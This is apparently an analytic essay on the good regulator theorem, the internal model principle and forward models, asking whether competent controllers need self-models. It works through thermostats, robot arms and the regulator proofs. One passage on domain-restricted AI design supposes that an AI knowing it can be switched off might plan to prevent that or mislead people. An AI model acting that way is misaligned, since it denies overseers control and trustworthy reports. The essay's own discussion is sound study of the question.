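# Must a competent controller model itself? The good regulator theorem, the internal model principle and forward models

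## The argument and the meanings of "model" and "self"

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with keeping some quantity (a temperature, a speed, the position of a limb) where somebody wants it. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, is the study of how animals and machines do this. Both fields contain versions of the claim that whatever controls well must contain a model of what it controls. Conant and Ashby (1970) gave the claim its best-known form, the good regulator theorem, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A few years later, control theorists proved the internal model principle, which sounds similar but makes a different claim. Neuroscientists who study movement developed their own version, in which the brain uses forward models to predict the results of its motor commands.

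Whether a competent controller must model itself depends a good deal on what "model" and "self" mean, and the literature uses "model", at least, in several senses. The argument for a self-model is that an animal or a robot controls its own body, so a competent one would seem to need a model of itself. By the same argument, it would seem impossible to build a capable AI system without a self-model.

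### A thermostat and a robot arm

A thermostat measures a building's temperature, compares it with the temperature the occupants have chosen (the set point), and switches the heating on or off according to the difference (the error). Engineers call the thermostat the controller and what it acts on, here the heating and the rooms, the plant. A disturbance is an influence that pushes the temperature away from the set point, such as an open door or a cold night. The arrangement forms a loop because the heating changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. Correction based on the error is called feedback.

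Åström and Murray (2006) point out in *Feedback Systems* that this description is a bit too simple even for a thermostat. The heating and the sensor both respond with a lag, so a good thermostat turns the heat off slightly before the room reaches the set point. Its designer has to take the behaviour of the plant into account. The dispute already arises here on a small scale, over whether the thermostat then *contains* a model of the room or was merely designed using one.

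A feedback controller acts only after something has gone wrong. The lecture slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* use the example of a boiler drum, a vessel in which the water level must stay steady while other equipment draws off steam. A feedback controller measures the level and adjusts the inflow. It copes poorly with a sudden jump in steam demand, because the drum holds little water. A feedforward controller measures the steam flow and changes the inflow before the level has moved. To do this, it needs at least a crude mathematical model of how the level responds to both the disturbance and the controller's own action, whereas feedback can work without a model. In practice, engineers usually combine the two, so that feedback corrects for the model's errors.

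Conant and Ashby make the same distinction in animals. A centre in a cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because the nervous system has already detected the cold at the skin. Conant and Ashby call the first, error-driven method "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and the rest of their paper mainly concerns regulation that responds to the cause of an error.

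A robot arm has the same parts as the thermostat, except that the plant is the machine's own body. Consider a single joint whose motor must move a link to some angle and hold it there. Daly writes in *Motion and Force Control*, a chapter of an open textbook, that the biggest drawback of controllers that respond only to error is that the joint cannot start to move until an error exists. Such a controller also needs an error to hold up a weight. Suppose the link weighs 2 kilograms and its centre of gravity is 30 centimetres from the joint. When the link is level, gravity turns it downwards with a torque of about 5.9 newton-metres. A motor that supplies 50 newton-metres per radian of error matches that torque only when the error is nearly seven degrees, so the arm sags by that much and stays there.

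One cure is to add an integral term, which sums the error over time. While the arm sags the sum grows, and it settles only when the motor's push matches the load and the error is gone. Nobody has to tell the controller what the link weighs. The other cure is to compute the torque in advance. For a single joint Daly gives the torque as

τ = I·θ̈ + m·g·r·cos θ + b·θ̇

where θ is the angle of the joint, θ̇ its speed and θ̈ its acceleration, I is the inertia of the link, m its mass, r the distance from the joint to its centre of gravity, g the acceleration due to gravity and b the friction. With estimates of these constants in memory, the controller can take the planned movement, put it into the equation and get the torque out before any error has arisen. The stored equation is a body model: information in a controller about the shape, dynamics or present state of its own body.

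### The argument, link by link

With this vocabulary the argument against a competent system without a self-model runs as follows.

1. A competent controller contains a model of what it controls.
2. An embodied controller (one with a body to move) controls that body, and so in part controls itself.
3. A competent embodied controller therefore contains a model of itself.
4. A system that its designers mean to have no self-model will therefore either be incompetent or acquire one.

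This argument is a reconstruction. The founding works on control assert some of its steps, but none presents the whole argument.

Conant and Ashby assert link 1, but more cautiously than in their title. Their theorem is about regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. They conclude from it that "success in regulation implies that a sufficiently similar model must have been built", and add that the model may simply have developed as the regulator improved. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) support link 2 in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, where they observe that living things generally regulate their own internal variables, such as body temperature, rather than their surroundings.

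Link 3 has less support. Conant and Ashby treat the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival, a clear case of self-regulation, yet they conclude that the brain must model its environment. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, also places what is modelled outside the controller, in the "exosystem" that generates the signals to follow. Virgo and colleagues are the most explicit, since their theorem covers both agents that regulate the environment and agents that regulate themselves, and "the model is of its environment either way". None of this refutes link 3. If an arm's controller controls the arm, then link 1, taken literally, does yield a model of the arm. But these authors did not draw that inference, and it still needs to be defended.

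Link 4 goes further still. Its second half, that the missing model will appear anyway, has a precursor in Conant and Ashby's remark about models that develop as a regulator improves. But that remark was about a model of the regulated system, and they did not discuss a designer who tries to keep one out. Link 4 also drops the restriction to embodied controllers in links 2 and 3, so it applies to any system, including an AI system with no limbs. To cover that case, someone would have to say what counts as the system's body.

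### What "model" can mean

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that "model" is hard to define. They consider a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and find no natural boundary between model and non-model. They also admit that almost any assertion, including their own title, could seemingly be made true by adjusting the definitions. They settle on an undemanding definition, in which the regulator is a model of the system if its actions are a function of the system's states, so that each state goes with one definite action. This is a *mapping model*. A thermostat that heats whenever the room is below 19 degrees qualifies, although its two actions, on and off, preserve almost no information about the room.

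The internal model principle uses a more demanding sense, the *dynamic copy*, in which part of the controller evolves by the same rule as the exosystem. The integral term in the robot arm is an example. A constant load follows the rule "the next value equals the present value", and so does the running sum once the error is zero. Wonham gives the integral term as the familiar example for a reference signal that jumps to a new value and stays there. The integral term would not be enough against a load that swung back and forth, and the controller would need a part that swings in step with the load. In general, letting the outside process move on a step and then looking up the matching controller state must give the same result as looking up the matching state first and then letting the controller move on a step. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) build their general definition of "model"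 on this condition in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, and they allow many states of the outside process to match one state of the model.

When people hear that an agent has a model of something, most probably think of a *predictive model*, which lets one compute the next state from the present state and an action. The arm's torque equation is a predictive model if it is solved for acceleration, because the present angle, speed and torque then determine where the link goes next. (For feedforward, the controller uses the equation the other way round, to compute the torque from the planned movement.) Wonham opens his paper with a 1943 passage by the psychologist Kenneth Craik about such a model, a working model in the mind that "enables us to predict events which have not yet occurred". The theorem that follows instead concerns a dynamic copy of the exosystem, which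 drives the controller and the plant. Neither of them affects the exosystem, so a copy of it holds no information about what the controller's actions bring about.

A system can have one of these without the others. The thermostat's on-off rule is a mapping model with no inner dynamics. The integral term is a dynamic copy, but it is not enough on its own to predict where the arm will be if the motor pushes harder. An arm might have an excellent predictive model in memory that its controller never uses. Baltieri and colleagues say it is unclear whether control theorists and cognitive scientists mean the same mathematical object by "internal model", and they claim only to take some first steps towards an answer. So proving link 1 in one sense of "model" does not prove link 3 in another.

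### What "self" can mean

In the robot arm, the self that follows from link 2 is the body: links, joints, masses and friction. A second possible meaning of "self" is the controller's own processing, which includes the computations that turn readings into torques and, in a more elaborate system, things like where its attention is. A third is the controller's status as a trained system. An AI system has this kind of self-knowledge if it contains the information that it is an AI, that somebody trained it, and that people can change it or switch it off.

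The arm shows how different a model of the body is from a model of the controller. Its torque equation contains estimates of inertia, mass and friction, which form a useful body model, but it has no term for the controller's computations. An engineer could move the program to a faster processor or rewrite it in another language without changing any number in the body model. Even if the circuit board that runs the program were bolted to the moving link, the body model would include only the few grams of mass it added, not what it computes.

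The engineer could also add a second layer to the program that records how long each calculation takes and switches to a cruder formula when the main one runs late. The controller would then contain a modest model of its own processing, but still no information about who wrote the program, whether training set any of its constants, or what the red button on the wall does. Conversely, a text-only system might produce accurate sentences about having been trained, even though it has no limbs to model and no record of its own computations.

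In link 2, therefore, "self" means the body, and link 3 uses the word in the same sense. Link 4 needs a stronger sense, because the designers it is meant for rarely worry about a machine that stores physical facts about itself, such as the weight of its forearm.

### Domain-restricted systems and the main positions

These designers are building a domain-restricted system, an AI system that is competent in one subject area, such as protein chemistry or running a chemical plant, but has little information about people or itself. The restriction is meant to make the system safer. A system with no information that it was trained, or that operators can switch it off, has little basis for planning to prevent them, and one with little information about people is poorly equipped to mislead them. If link 4 is right, the design is unstable, because the system will either lack competence without the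 missing knowledge or acquire that knowledge during training.

Opinions differ widely on whether control needs a model at all. Conant and Ashby hold that the best and simplest regulators must make models. Theorists of the internal model principle say that perfect regulation requires what *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) calls "a dynamical copy of the signal generator". Many neuroscientists argue that skilled movement depends on forward models, which take in a copy of the motor command (an efference copy). Some brain theorists go further and claim that the brain must model its own attention, or the condition of the body it keeps alive. Newer theorems tie the need for a predictive model to the range of tasks an agent can handle.

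Researchers in embodied robotics, by contrast, stress how much the body and its surroundings do without the controller. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) sets out to measure how much simpler this allows the controller to be. Virgo and colleagues hold that a model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, and that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to every good regulator, including a doorstop.

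## The good regulator theorem and what its proof shows

By 1970 people were building models of many things they wanted to control. Conant and Ashby mention the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. The builders hoped a model would help, but a colleague or sponsor could always object that some other method was better and the model a waste of time. Conant and Ashby wanted to end this argument by moving model-making "from optional to compulsory". Someone designing a regulator for an airport could then start by modelling the traffic, without worrying that the work would be useless.

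Conant and Ashby also called the theorem a foundation for a "theoretical neurology". Researchers had often suggested that the brain might model its surroundings, and a proof would show that any brain must. Conant and Ashby compared the brain with the heart. Two centuries earlier, people assumed that however the heart pumped was the right way. Engineers have since learned enough about pumps to know what a heart should do and to measure how efficiently it does it. The theorem was supposed to supply a similar standard for the brain.

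Many later writers have accepted the title's claim. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who cite the theorem as proof that a good controller needs an internal model. One group of psychologists uses it to support the view that the brain simulates possible futures. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the theorem as an argument for machine consciousness, but grants "entirely" that it shows that regulation requires internal models. The proof is short enough for readers to check whether it shows this.

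### The set-up

Conant and Ashby divide the world into sets of events. R contains the events in the regulator, treated here as its actions, and S contains the events in the rest of the system. An event from R and an event from S together determine an outcome in Z by a fixed rule ψ, so that Z = ψ(R, S). D is the set of disturbances that drive S, and G is the subset of Z containing the good outcomes.

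The system's events occur with fixed probabilities, p(S). A regulator is a conditional distribution, p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action for each event. A regulator can therefore act at random, for example by tossing a coin on mild days. Together, p(S), p(R|S) and ψ determine the probability of every outcome.

A natural definition of a good regulator would be one that keeps the outcome inside G. The paper starts from that definition but then replaces it with another, on which regulation is successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

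H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Conant and Ashby prefer it to the average size of the error because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

Suppose a regulator controls the temperature of a room. The weather is cold with probability 1/4, mild with probability 1/2 and hot with probability 1/4. The regulator can heat, idle or cool, and the resulting temperatures in degrees Celsius are as follows.

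| Action | Cold (1/4) | Mild (1/2) | Hot (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Idle | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| Cool | 8 | 14 | 20 |

If the regulator always idles, the room is at 14, 20 or 26 degrees with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The entropy is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, which is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the temperature. Half the time, "Is it 20?" is enough, and otherwise "Is it 14?" is also needed.

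If the regulator instead heats when the weather is cold, idles when it is mild and cools when it is hot, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero. Conant and Ashby call the rule that matches actions to weather the regulator's model of the weather.

### The proof, step by step

The main step in the proof is a lemma that if a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, all the actions it might take in a given state of the system lead to the same outcome. The regulator may still choose among those actions at random.

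A regulator breaks this condition if it heats on cold days and cools on hot ones, but on mild days idles or heats with equal probability. On a mild day, idling gives 20 degrees and heating gives 26. Over all days the room is at 20 degrees with probability 3/4 and at 26 with probability 1/4, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator idles on three mild days out of four, the probabilities become 7/8 and 1/8, and the entropy falls to 0.54 bits. If it idles on every mild day, the entropy is zero.

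The general argument works the same way. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b, and that over all states a has probability p and b has a probability q no greater than p. Making the regulator produce a more often in that state moves an amount δ of probability from b to a. As δ grows, the entropy changes at the rate log₂((q − δ)/(p + δ)). For δ > 0 the fraction is below 1, so the logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. The original regulator therefore did not achieve the lowest possible entropy, and this contradiction proves the lemma.

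The last step of the proof removes unnecessary randomness from the regulator. Suppose the room has a gas heater and an electric heater that warm it equally, and the regulator tosses a coin to choose between them on cold days. The lemma permits this because the room reaches 20 degrees either way. But the regulator could use the same heater every cold day without changing the outcomes. Making such a choice for every state of the system gives a regulator with one definite action per state, so R = h(S) for some mapping h. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator the simplest of the optimal ones.

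The mathematics is sound, or at least easy to make sound, though the paper assumes for convenience that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. But the proof shows only that for any optimal regulator, there is an equally good one that does not use randomness. It does not show that every good regulator is a mapping from S to R, let alone that every good regulator contains a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge part of this in their first comment on the theorem, where they write that some optimal regulators are not models, and that those are "all unnecessarily complex". The title is therefore too strong even by the paper's own account, as Virgo and colleagues point out, crediting earlier blog posts by Baez (2016) and Wentworth (2021).

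Thobani also doubts that "simplest" is the right word. The proof measures complexity by the randomness left in the regulator's action once the state is known, but a noiseless regulator may be harder to build than a slightly noisy one. If an engineer already has a slightly erratic switch, and its randomness does no harm, there is no reason to replace it.

### A rule that ignores the weather

Suppose the room's regulator can also seal the room, which is so well insulated that the temperature then stays at 20 degrees whatever the weather. The rule "always seal" gives the temperature zero entropy, so it is optimal. It assigns one action to each kind of weather, so it is also a mapping from S to R. Under the theorem, it is therefore a model of the weather, even though the regulator does the same thing every day and you couldn't learn anything about the weather by watching it.

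The proof gives no reason to prefer the matching rule over the constant one. Eight deterministic rules achieve zero entropy, because in each of the three kinds of weather the regulator can either seal the room or take the matching action. All eight are equally simple in the paper's sense. If simplicity instead meant that a regulator's actions varied little, "always seal" would be the simplest rule, and choosing the simplest regulator would mean choosing one that does not resemble a model.

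Thobani makes the objection with a golfer whose putter can point anywhere between 60 and 120 degrees, on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a good regulator and a function of where the hole is, but it is hard to see what it models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem in *General agents contain world models*, when they compare the good regulator theorem with their own theorem about agents with many goals. They read the 1970 theorem as showing only that an agent that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy, which they do not regard as meaningful evidence of a model because the policy could be constant. Even this reading slightly overstates the result, since an optimal regulator may still choose between two heaters at random.

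One might object that these cases are rigged, because the golfer contributes nothing and the sealed room hardly needs a regulator. *The Algorithmic Regulator* in effect builds this objection into its definition of a good regulator, which requires that the output have a shorter shortest description with the regulator switched on than with it switched off. Let Δ be the number of bits saved, and M the number of bits shared by the descriptions of the regulator and the world. Given the output, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). A regulator that saves many bits but shares few with the world is therefore improbable.

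This removes the golfer as a counterexample, since the ball goes in whatever the angle and Δ is zero. The sealed room is harder. If the weather is irregular over a long period, sealing the room saves many bits, but "always seal" is a very short program and can share only a few bits with the weather. The bound makes such a case improbable under a prior that favours short programs, but does not rule it out. A regulator that makes a large difference therefore gives us reason to suspect shared structure, which is weaker than the necessity Conant and Ashby sought.

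### Low entropy and good outcomes

Suppose the sealed room settles at 35 degrees instead of 20. The entropy is still zero, so by the paper's criterion sealing the room is perfect regulation. Now suppose a different heating system brings the room to 19 degrees in cold weather, 20 in mild and 21 in hot. Most people would be happy with this, but the three outcomes have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1.5 bits, the same as if the regulator had done nothing and left the room at 14, 20 or 26. Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are or whether anybody wants them.

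The criterion has some merit. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have regarded keeping the outcome within a narrow range as the hard part, and the choice of range as a matter of taste. That fits a machine with a dial, where someone who can hold the temperature steady at 35 degrees can usually hold it steady at 20. Grouping the outcomes before computing the entropy, so that everything from 19 to 21 degrees counts as "comfortable", also gives the good heating system zero entropy. But the room at 35 degrees still has zero entropy too, because the measure does not depend on which outcomes are good.

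I think this objection, though correct, does less damage than its prominence suggests.

The conclusion still follows under the original definition of success, which requires the outcome to fall inside G. For each kind of weather, the regulator can pick one action that leads to a good outcome and take it every time. This is again a mapping from S to R, and the proof no longer uses entropy. Under this definition, a room at 35 degrees no longer counts as a success, but "always seal" still counts as a model whenever the sealed room is comfortable.

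### What the regulator has to know

The proof assumes that a designer can set p(R|S) freely, which in effect gives the regulator full information about the system's state. If the room's regulator had a weather sensor that was wrong one day in ten, it would sometimes heat on a mild day. Its action would be a function of the sensor's reading, not of the weather, even if no regulator could do better with the same sensor. The theorem and its proof don't cover imperfect sensing, which is normal for animals and robots.

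Full information also makes the word "model" less apt. People who say the brain models the world usually mean that it infers hidden facts from incomplete evidence. A regulator that receives the state of the system as its input has nothing to infer. It could pass the word "cold" straight to a switch that turns on the heater, and its output would still be a function of S. Later repairs of the theorem drop the assumption of full information and add a variety of tasks, so the regulator benefits from storing what it has learned.

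An ordinary thermostat fits the set-up even less well, because it measures the room temperature, which is an outcome, rather than the weather, which is the disturbance. Conant and Ashby hold that the theorem still applies, since information about the disturbance reaches the regulator through the system. They add that the variables may include earlier values, so one could put the present room temperature in S and let Z be the temperature an hour from now. But the present temperature depends on what the thermostat did an hour ago, whereas the proof holds p(S) fixed while comparing regulators. The argument therefore works for a single step, with the past taken as given, but it does not show which rule is best when the thermostat runs all winter.

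### The best case for the theorem

Conant and Ashby knew that their definition of "model" was one of many. Their theorem is useful as a guide to where to look for good regulators. The room with three actions and three kinds of weather has infinitely many possible regulators if every mixture of actions is allowed, but only 27 mappings from weather to action. A designer who wants the lowest entropy needs to consider only those 27.

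This falls short of their advice to designers, however. A designer could find the matching rule by trying all 27 mappings and keeping the best, without writing down what heating does to a room. The finished rule also uses only three of the nine entries in the table of temperatures, so someone who knew only the rule could not tell that heating on a hot day brings the room to 32 degrees. A predictive model would contain that information. The designer of an airport's control system may well want such a model, but the theorem does not show that the designer or the regulator needs one.

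There is a stronger reading, which Conant and Ashby offer for regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. Here the system and the regulator share an input. Suppose that both respond to the air pressure and wind at noon. The atmosphere turns this input into the evening's weather, and the regulator turns it into an action for the evening. If i stands for the noon conditions, σ(i) for the weather that follows and ρ(i) for the regulator's action, the theorem gives

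ρ(i) = h(σ(i))

for every i. The regulator never receives the evening's weather, yet its action comes out as if it had first worked out the weather and then looked up what to do. It also has to treat two noon conditions alike whenever they lead to the same weather. With the three original actions, each kind of weather needs a different response, so anyone could read the evening's weather off the regulator's action at noon. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, and it is the best defence of the paper's title.

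Even so, the defence depends on features of the example that the theorem does not guarantee. The noon conditions must determine the weather, or the regulator's action cannot be a function of the weather. Each kind of weather must also require a different action. If the regulator can seal the room, h may be constant, and the equation then holds even for a regulator that ignores the noon conditions. According to the paper's abstract, the regulator will be "isomorphic" with the system, meaning that their states correspond one to one. The proof establishes a mapping, but it is one-to-one only if the table of outcomes requires it.

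### Where the regulator stands in the set-up

The theorem relates the regulator R to S, which contains the events in the rest of the system and excludes the regulator's own events. It therefore has no bearing on whether R models itself.

Putting the regulator's events into S would not help either. Any variable is a function of itself, so every regulator, good or bad, would then qualify as a model of itself, and the result would be trivial. The proof would also fail, because it varies the regulator while holding the probabilities in S fixed, which is impossible if S includes the regulator.

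One can choose whether to count the body as part of the regulator. Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant. R contains only the variables in the hunter's brain. The flight of the bird and the movement of the gun belong to S, and the hunter's posture at that moment is among the disturbances, along with the wind and the light. Their example therefore places the hunter's body outside the regulator, as something the brain has to cope with.

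To count the body in S in the room example, we can treat the heater as the regulator's body and suppose that half the time, independently of the weather, it is worn and gives half the usual heat. On a cold day, a worn heater at its normal setting brings the room only to 17 degrees. A regulator that ignores wear leaves the room at 17 degrees one day in eight, and the entropy is 0.54 bits. A high setting, which doubles the heat, would bring the room to 20 degrees on a cold day if the heater is worn, but to 26 if it is sound. To get the entropy back to zero, the regulator has to use the high setting on cold days when the heater is worn and the normal setting on cold days when it is sound.

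The regulator's actions now depend on the state of its own body, and on a cold day an observer could infer the heater's condition from its setting. This is a model of the body in the weak sense of a mapping model, so the theorem gives some support to link 3 of the argument for a self-model. But it does so only where the body's state varies and affects which action is best. On mild and hot days, the regulator does the same thing whether or not the heater is worn. If some other action worked equally well with a sound heater and a worn one, the regulator's actions would not need to depend on the wear, just as they don't depend on the weather when it seals the room.

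The theorem hardly concerns fixed features of the body. The robot arm described earlier needs about 5.9 newton-metres to hold its 2-kilogram link level. If the weight never changes, a rule that always supplies 5.9 newton-metres in that position is enough. The same number would suit a link twice as heavy with its centre of gravity half as far from the joint, so nobody could work out the weight from it. The action has to vary with the load only if the load itself varies, for example if the arm sometimes carries another kilogram at the link's centre of gravity and then needs about 8.8 newton-metres.

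One could treat part of the controller the same way. An engineer might define R as a supervising program and count the main program, with its occasional delays, as part of S. The best supervisor's actions might then have to depend on whether the main program was running late. But the supervisor's own computations would still be part of R, and the theorem would still place no condition on whether it models them.

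## The internal model principle and what a controller must copy

Conant and Ashby's proof compares rules for a single step and assumes that the regulator has full information about the system's state. But most engineered controllers run for years and often receive only the error. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) asked what such a controller must contain to remove the error completely, even when the plant differs slightly from the one it was designed for.

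Control theorists call regulation robust, or structurally stable, if it survives small changes in the system's parameters. Francis and Wonham proved that robust regulation of a linear system, in which doubling every input doubles every output, requires feedback of the regulated quantity. The feedback loop must also contain a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics of the signals the controller has to follow or reject. "Reduplicated" means that a controller of several quantities needs a copy of the model for each, so an arm that must hold two joints steady needs two copies.

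Engineers relied on the idea long before anyone proved it. Wonham traces it to the control theory that Bell Telephone Laboratories had worked out by the 1930s. According to that theory, a controller that uses only error feedback must react very strongly to the error (have a high gain) to shrink it, while adding a model of the signal's source removes the error altogether at a moderate gain.

### A constant disturbance

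Consider a plant whose output y drifts back to zero when left alone, and which responds to the controller's action u and a disturbance d as follows:

dy/dt = −y + k(u + d)

Engineers write this plant as k/(s+1), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time and k is how strongly the plant responds to a push. The desired output is zero, so y is also the error. Suppose the disturbance is a constant 1.

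A proportional controller with a gain of 9 sets u = −9y. Once the output settles, dy/dt is zero, so y = k(1 − 9y), which gives y = k/(1 + 9k). The error is 0.1 when k = 1 and about 0.105 when k = 2. The robot arm sagged under its own weight for the same reason. Raising the gain to 99 cuts the error to about 0.01, but no finite gain brings it to zero, and in a real plant with delays a high gain tends to make the loop oscillate.

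An integrating controller, like the arm's integral term, sets du/dt = −y. The loop can settle only at y = 0 and u = −1, and it does settle there for any positive k. If k is negative, the controller pushes in the wrong direction and the loop diverges, so the designer has to know at least the sign of the plant's response.

The integrator is the "model" here, as it was in the arm, because once the error is zero, it follows the same rule as the constant disturbance, du/dt = 0. It ends at −1 whether k is 1 or 2, so nobody could infer the plant's strength from the controller. If the disturbance had acted on the plant's output instead of its input, the integrator would have ended at −1/k. That value combines the plant's strength with the size of the disturbance, but the integrator would still follow the same rule.

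A controller that does not have to be robust can work without its own integrator. Suppose there is no disturbance and the output y should match a constant reference r, so the error is e = r − y. The controller u = 9e + r achieves this only when k = 1. When k = 2, the output settles about 5 per cent too high, because the designer calibrated the controller for a plant with k = 1.

Gonzalez and Antsaklis (1989), in *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking*, reject the belief that regulation of this non-robust kind involves no internal model, and the calibrated controller fits their claim. Since r = e + y, the plant's equation at k = 1 becomes

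dy/dt = −y + 9e + e + y = 10e

so the output integrates the error. Controller and plant together form an integrator, but only while k is exactly 1. If regulation has to stay perfect as k changes, the integrator must be in the controller, where changes in the plant cannot spoil it.

A plant may also contain the right dynamics by nature. According to Żak's *The Internal Model Principle* (2018), a linear loop that has to follow a reference must be stable, and its controller and plant together must contain the dynamics that generate the reference. The angle of a robot's joint is the running sum of its speed, so an unloaded joint can reach a set angle under proportional control alone. The arm still sags under a load because the load acts on the joint before that summation.

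### Signals that change

A single integrator cannot track a steadily rising reference without error. In Żak's example, the plant is 1/(s+2) and the reference rises by one unit per second. With one integrator, the output follows at the right speed but stays 2 units behind. Two integrators in series supply the missing dynamics, but they make this loop unstable and the error grows without limit. Adding the output of the first integrator to that of the second stabilizes the loop and removes the steady error. The controller therefore needs a copy of the signal's dynamics, but the rest of it must also suit the plant.

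A sinusoidal disturbance calls for something else again. If d = sin t acts on the earlier plant with k = 1, the output swings by about 0.71 either side of zero without any controller. With the integrating controller it swings by 1, so the integrator makes matters worse. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, writes the source of a sinusoid with frequency ω as a pair of equations, dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −ω²x₁. The controller needs a part that obeys these equations when the error is zero. For the present plant, one can feed the error into the second equation and use x₂ as the action:

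dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −ω²x₁ − y, u = x₂

With ω = 1, this removes the swing completely for any positive k. The designer doesn't need to know the size of the disturbance or when its peaks come, because the early errors adjust the oscillator to match both. But the oscillator's frequency has to match the disturbance's. If the disturbance is 10 per cent faster, the output still swings by about 0.23.

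The integrator is unusual in having no such number to get right. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, say it "requires no calibration at all" and link this to its success in industry. For richer signals, they consider an exact internal generator unrealistic. A controller can adjust the generator's frequency as it runs, but they think the history of adaptive control shows that this makes the controller less robust. They suggest regulating events instead, such as a pendulum passing its lowest point, which happens in many different swings. They concede that no theory of event regulation exists yet.

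The principle has a further limit in nonlinear systems. Hepburn and Wonham (1984), in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds*, extended the theory to smooth nonlinear systems. But *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) proves that for some very simple nonlinear systems, no smooth controller with finitely many variables, whether or not it contains an internal model, can keep the error at zero under all small changes to the system.

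### Wonham's abstract version

Wonham (1976) proved a version for abstract automata, without differential equations, and the 2018 paper states it in terms of plain sets and functions. For example, suppose a platform gets a push d that alternates between +1 and −1 at each step. The controller has a state c, also +1 or −1, and pushes back by that amount, so the error is d − c. If the error is zero, c changes sign for the next step. Otherwise it stays the same. Suppose the controller starts out of step, with d = +1 and c = −1. On the next step d is −1 and c is still −1, so the error is zero. From then on, c changes sign with d and the error stays zero.

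A joint state x lists the states of the exosystem (here, the source of the pushes), the controller and the plant. The update rule α turns each joint state into the next. The projection γ picks out the controller's state, γ(x). K is the set of joint states in which the error is zero. The exosystem has its own update rule, α_E, because nothing in the loop affects it.

Wonham makes four assumptions. The first, internal stability, means that wherever the whole system starts, it ends up in a set of joint states containing exactly one for each state of the exosystem. The initial states of the controller and plant stop mattering, and both follow the exosystem like "an attentive but passive audience" listening to an orchestra. On the platform, this takes at most one step. Perfect regulation means that all these final states lie in K.

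Error feedback means that while the system is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The idea is that the error is the controller's only input, so nothing outside affects the controller while the error is zero. A controller with a sensor on the pushes would break this assumption, because the sensor's readings would still affect it after the error had vanished.

Detectability means that someone who watched only the controller's states for long enough could work out which of the final joint states the system had started from. It rules out features of the exosystem that make no difference to the controller. If a red or green light accompanied each push and the controller ignored it, no one could prove that the controller copies the colours. Wonham notes that one can drop the requirement by leaving such features out of the exosystem.

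Thobani explains why detectability and error feedback are compatible. The controller's states can reveal the exosystem's state even while nothing from the exosystem is reaching the controller, because the errors at the beginning supply the information and the controller can then carry on without further input.

Let m(e) be the controller state that accompanies the exosystem state e in the long run. Wonham's theorem has three conclusions:

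1. While the error is zero, the controller has an update rule of its own. There is a unique α_C such that α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K.
2. This rule matches the exosystem's rule: α_C(m(e)) = m(α_E(e)) for every e.
3. The match leaves nothing out. If e and e′ are different, so are m(e) and m(e′).

For the platform, α_C is "change sign", which is also the rule for the pushes.

Conclusion 1 follows directly from error feedback, and conclusion 2 is the same equation applied to the final states. For conclusion 3, suppose two different exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state. The controller's next state, and every later one, would then be the same in both cases because of error feedback. Someone watching the controller could never tell the two exosystem states apart, which contradicts detectability.

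### How much the assumptions already contain

The proof is short enough to raise the suspicion that its assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. Thobani points out that giving the controller its own update rule does little more than restate error feedback, and that internal stability already supplies a function from exosystem states to controller states, so only the one-to-one match is new. A forum post, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, makes a similar complaint about the linear version. Its author, a graduate student, reports that an engineering teacher called the result trivial, and concludes that it only shows that two notions of containing a model are equivalent.

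The usual reply is that real regulators meet the assumptions. In the standard feedback design, the controller receives only the error, so it satisfies the error-feedback assumption. Wonham also has a second theorem that derives error feedback from robustness, meaning that regulation stays perfect while the parameters of the exosystem and the plant vary. Wonham assumes variation rich enough that, for a given state of the controller, the exosystem and the plant can be in any of their states. The controller must move to the same next state in all these cases, so that next state can depend only on its present one. Deriving error feedback is an improvement on assuming it, though such rich variation is itself a strong assumption.

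Even if the theorem is easy to prove, it rules out some controllers. For the plant k/(s+1), it excludes every purely proportional controller under a constant disturbance and a lone integrator under a sinusoidal one. An engineer who ignored it would waste time tuning controllers that cannot fully reject these disturbances.

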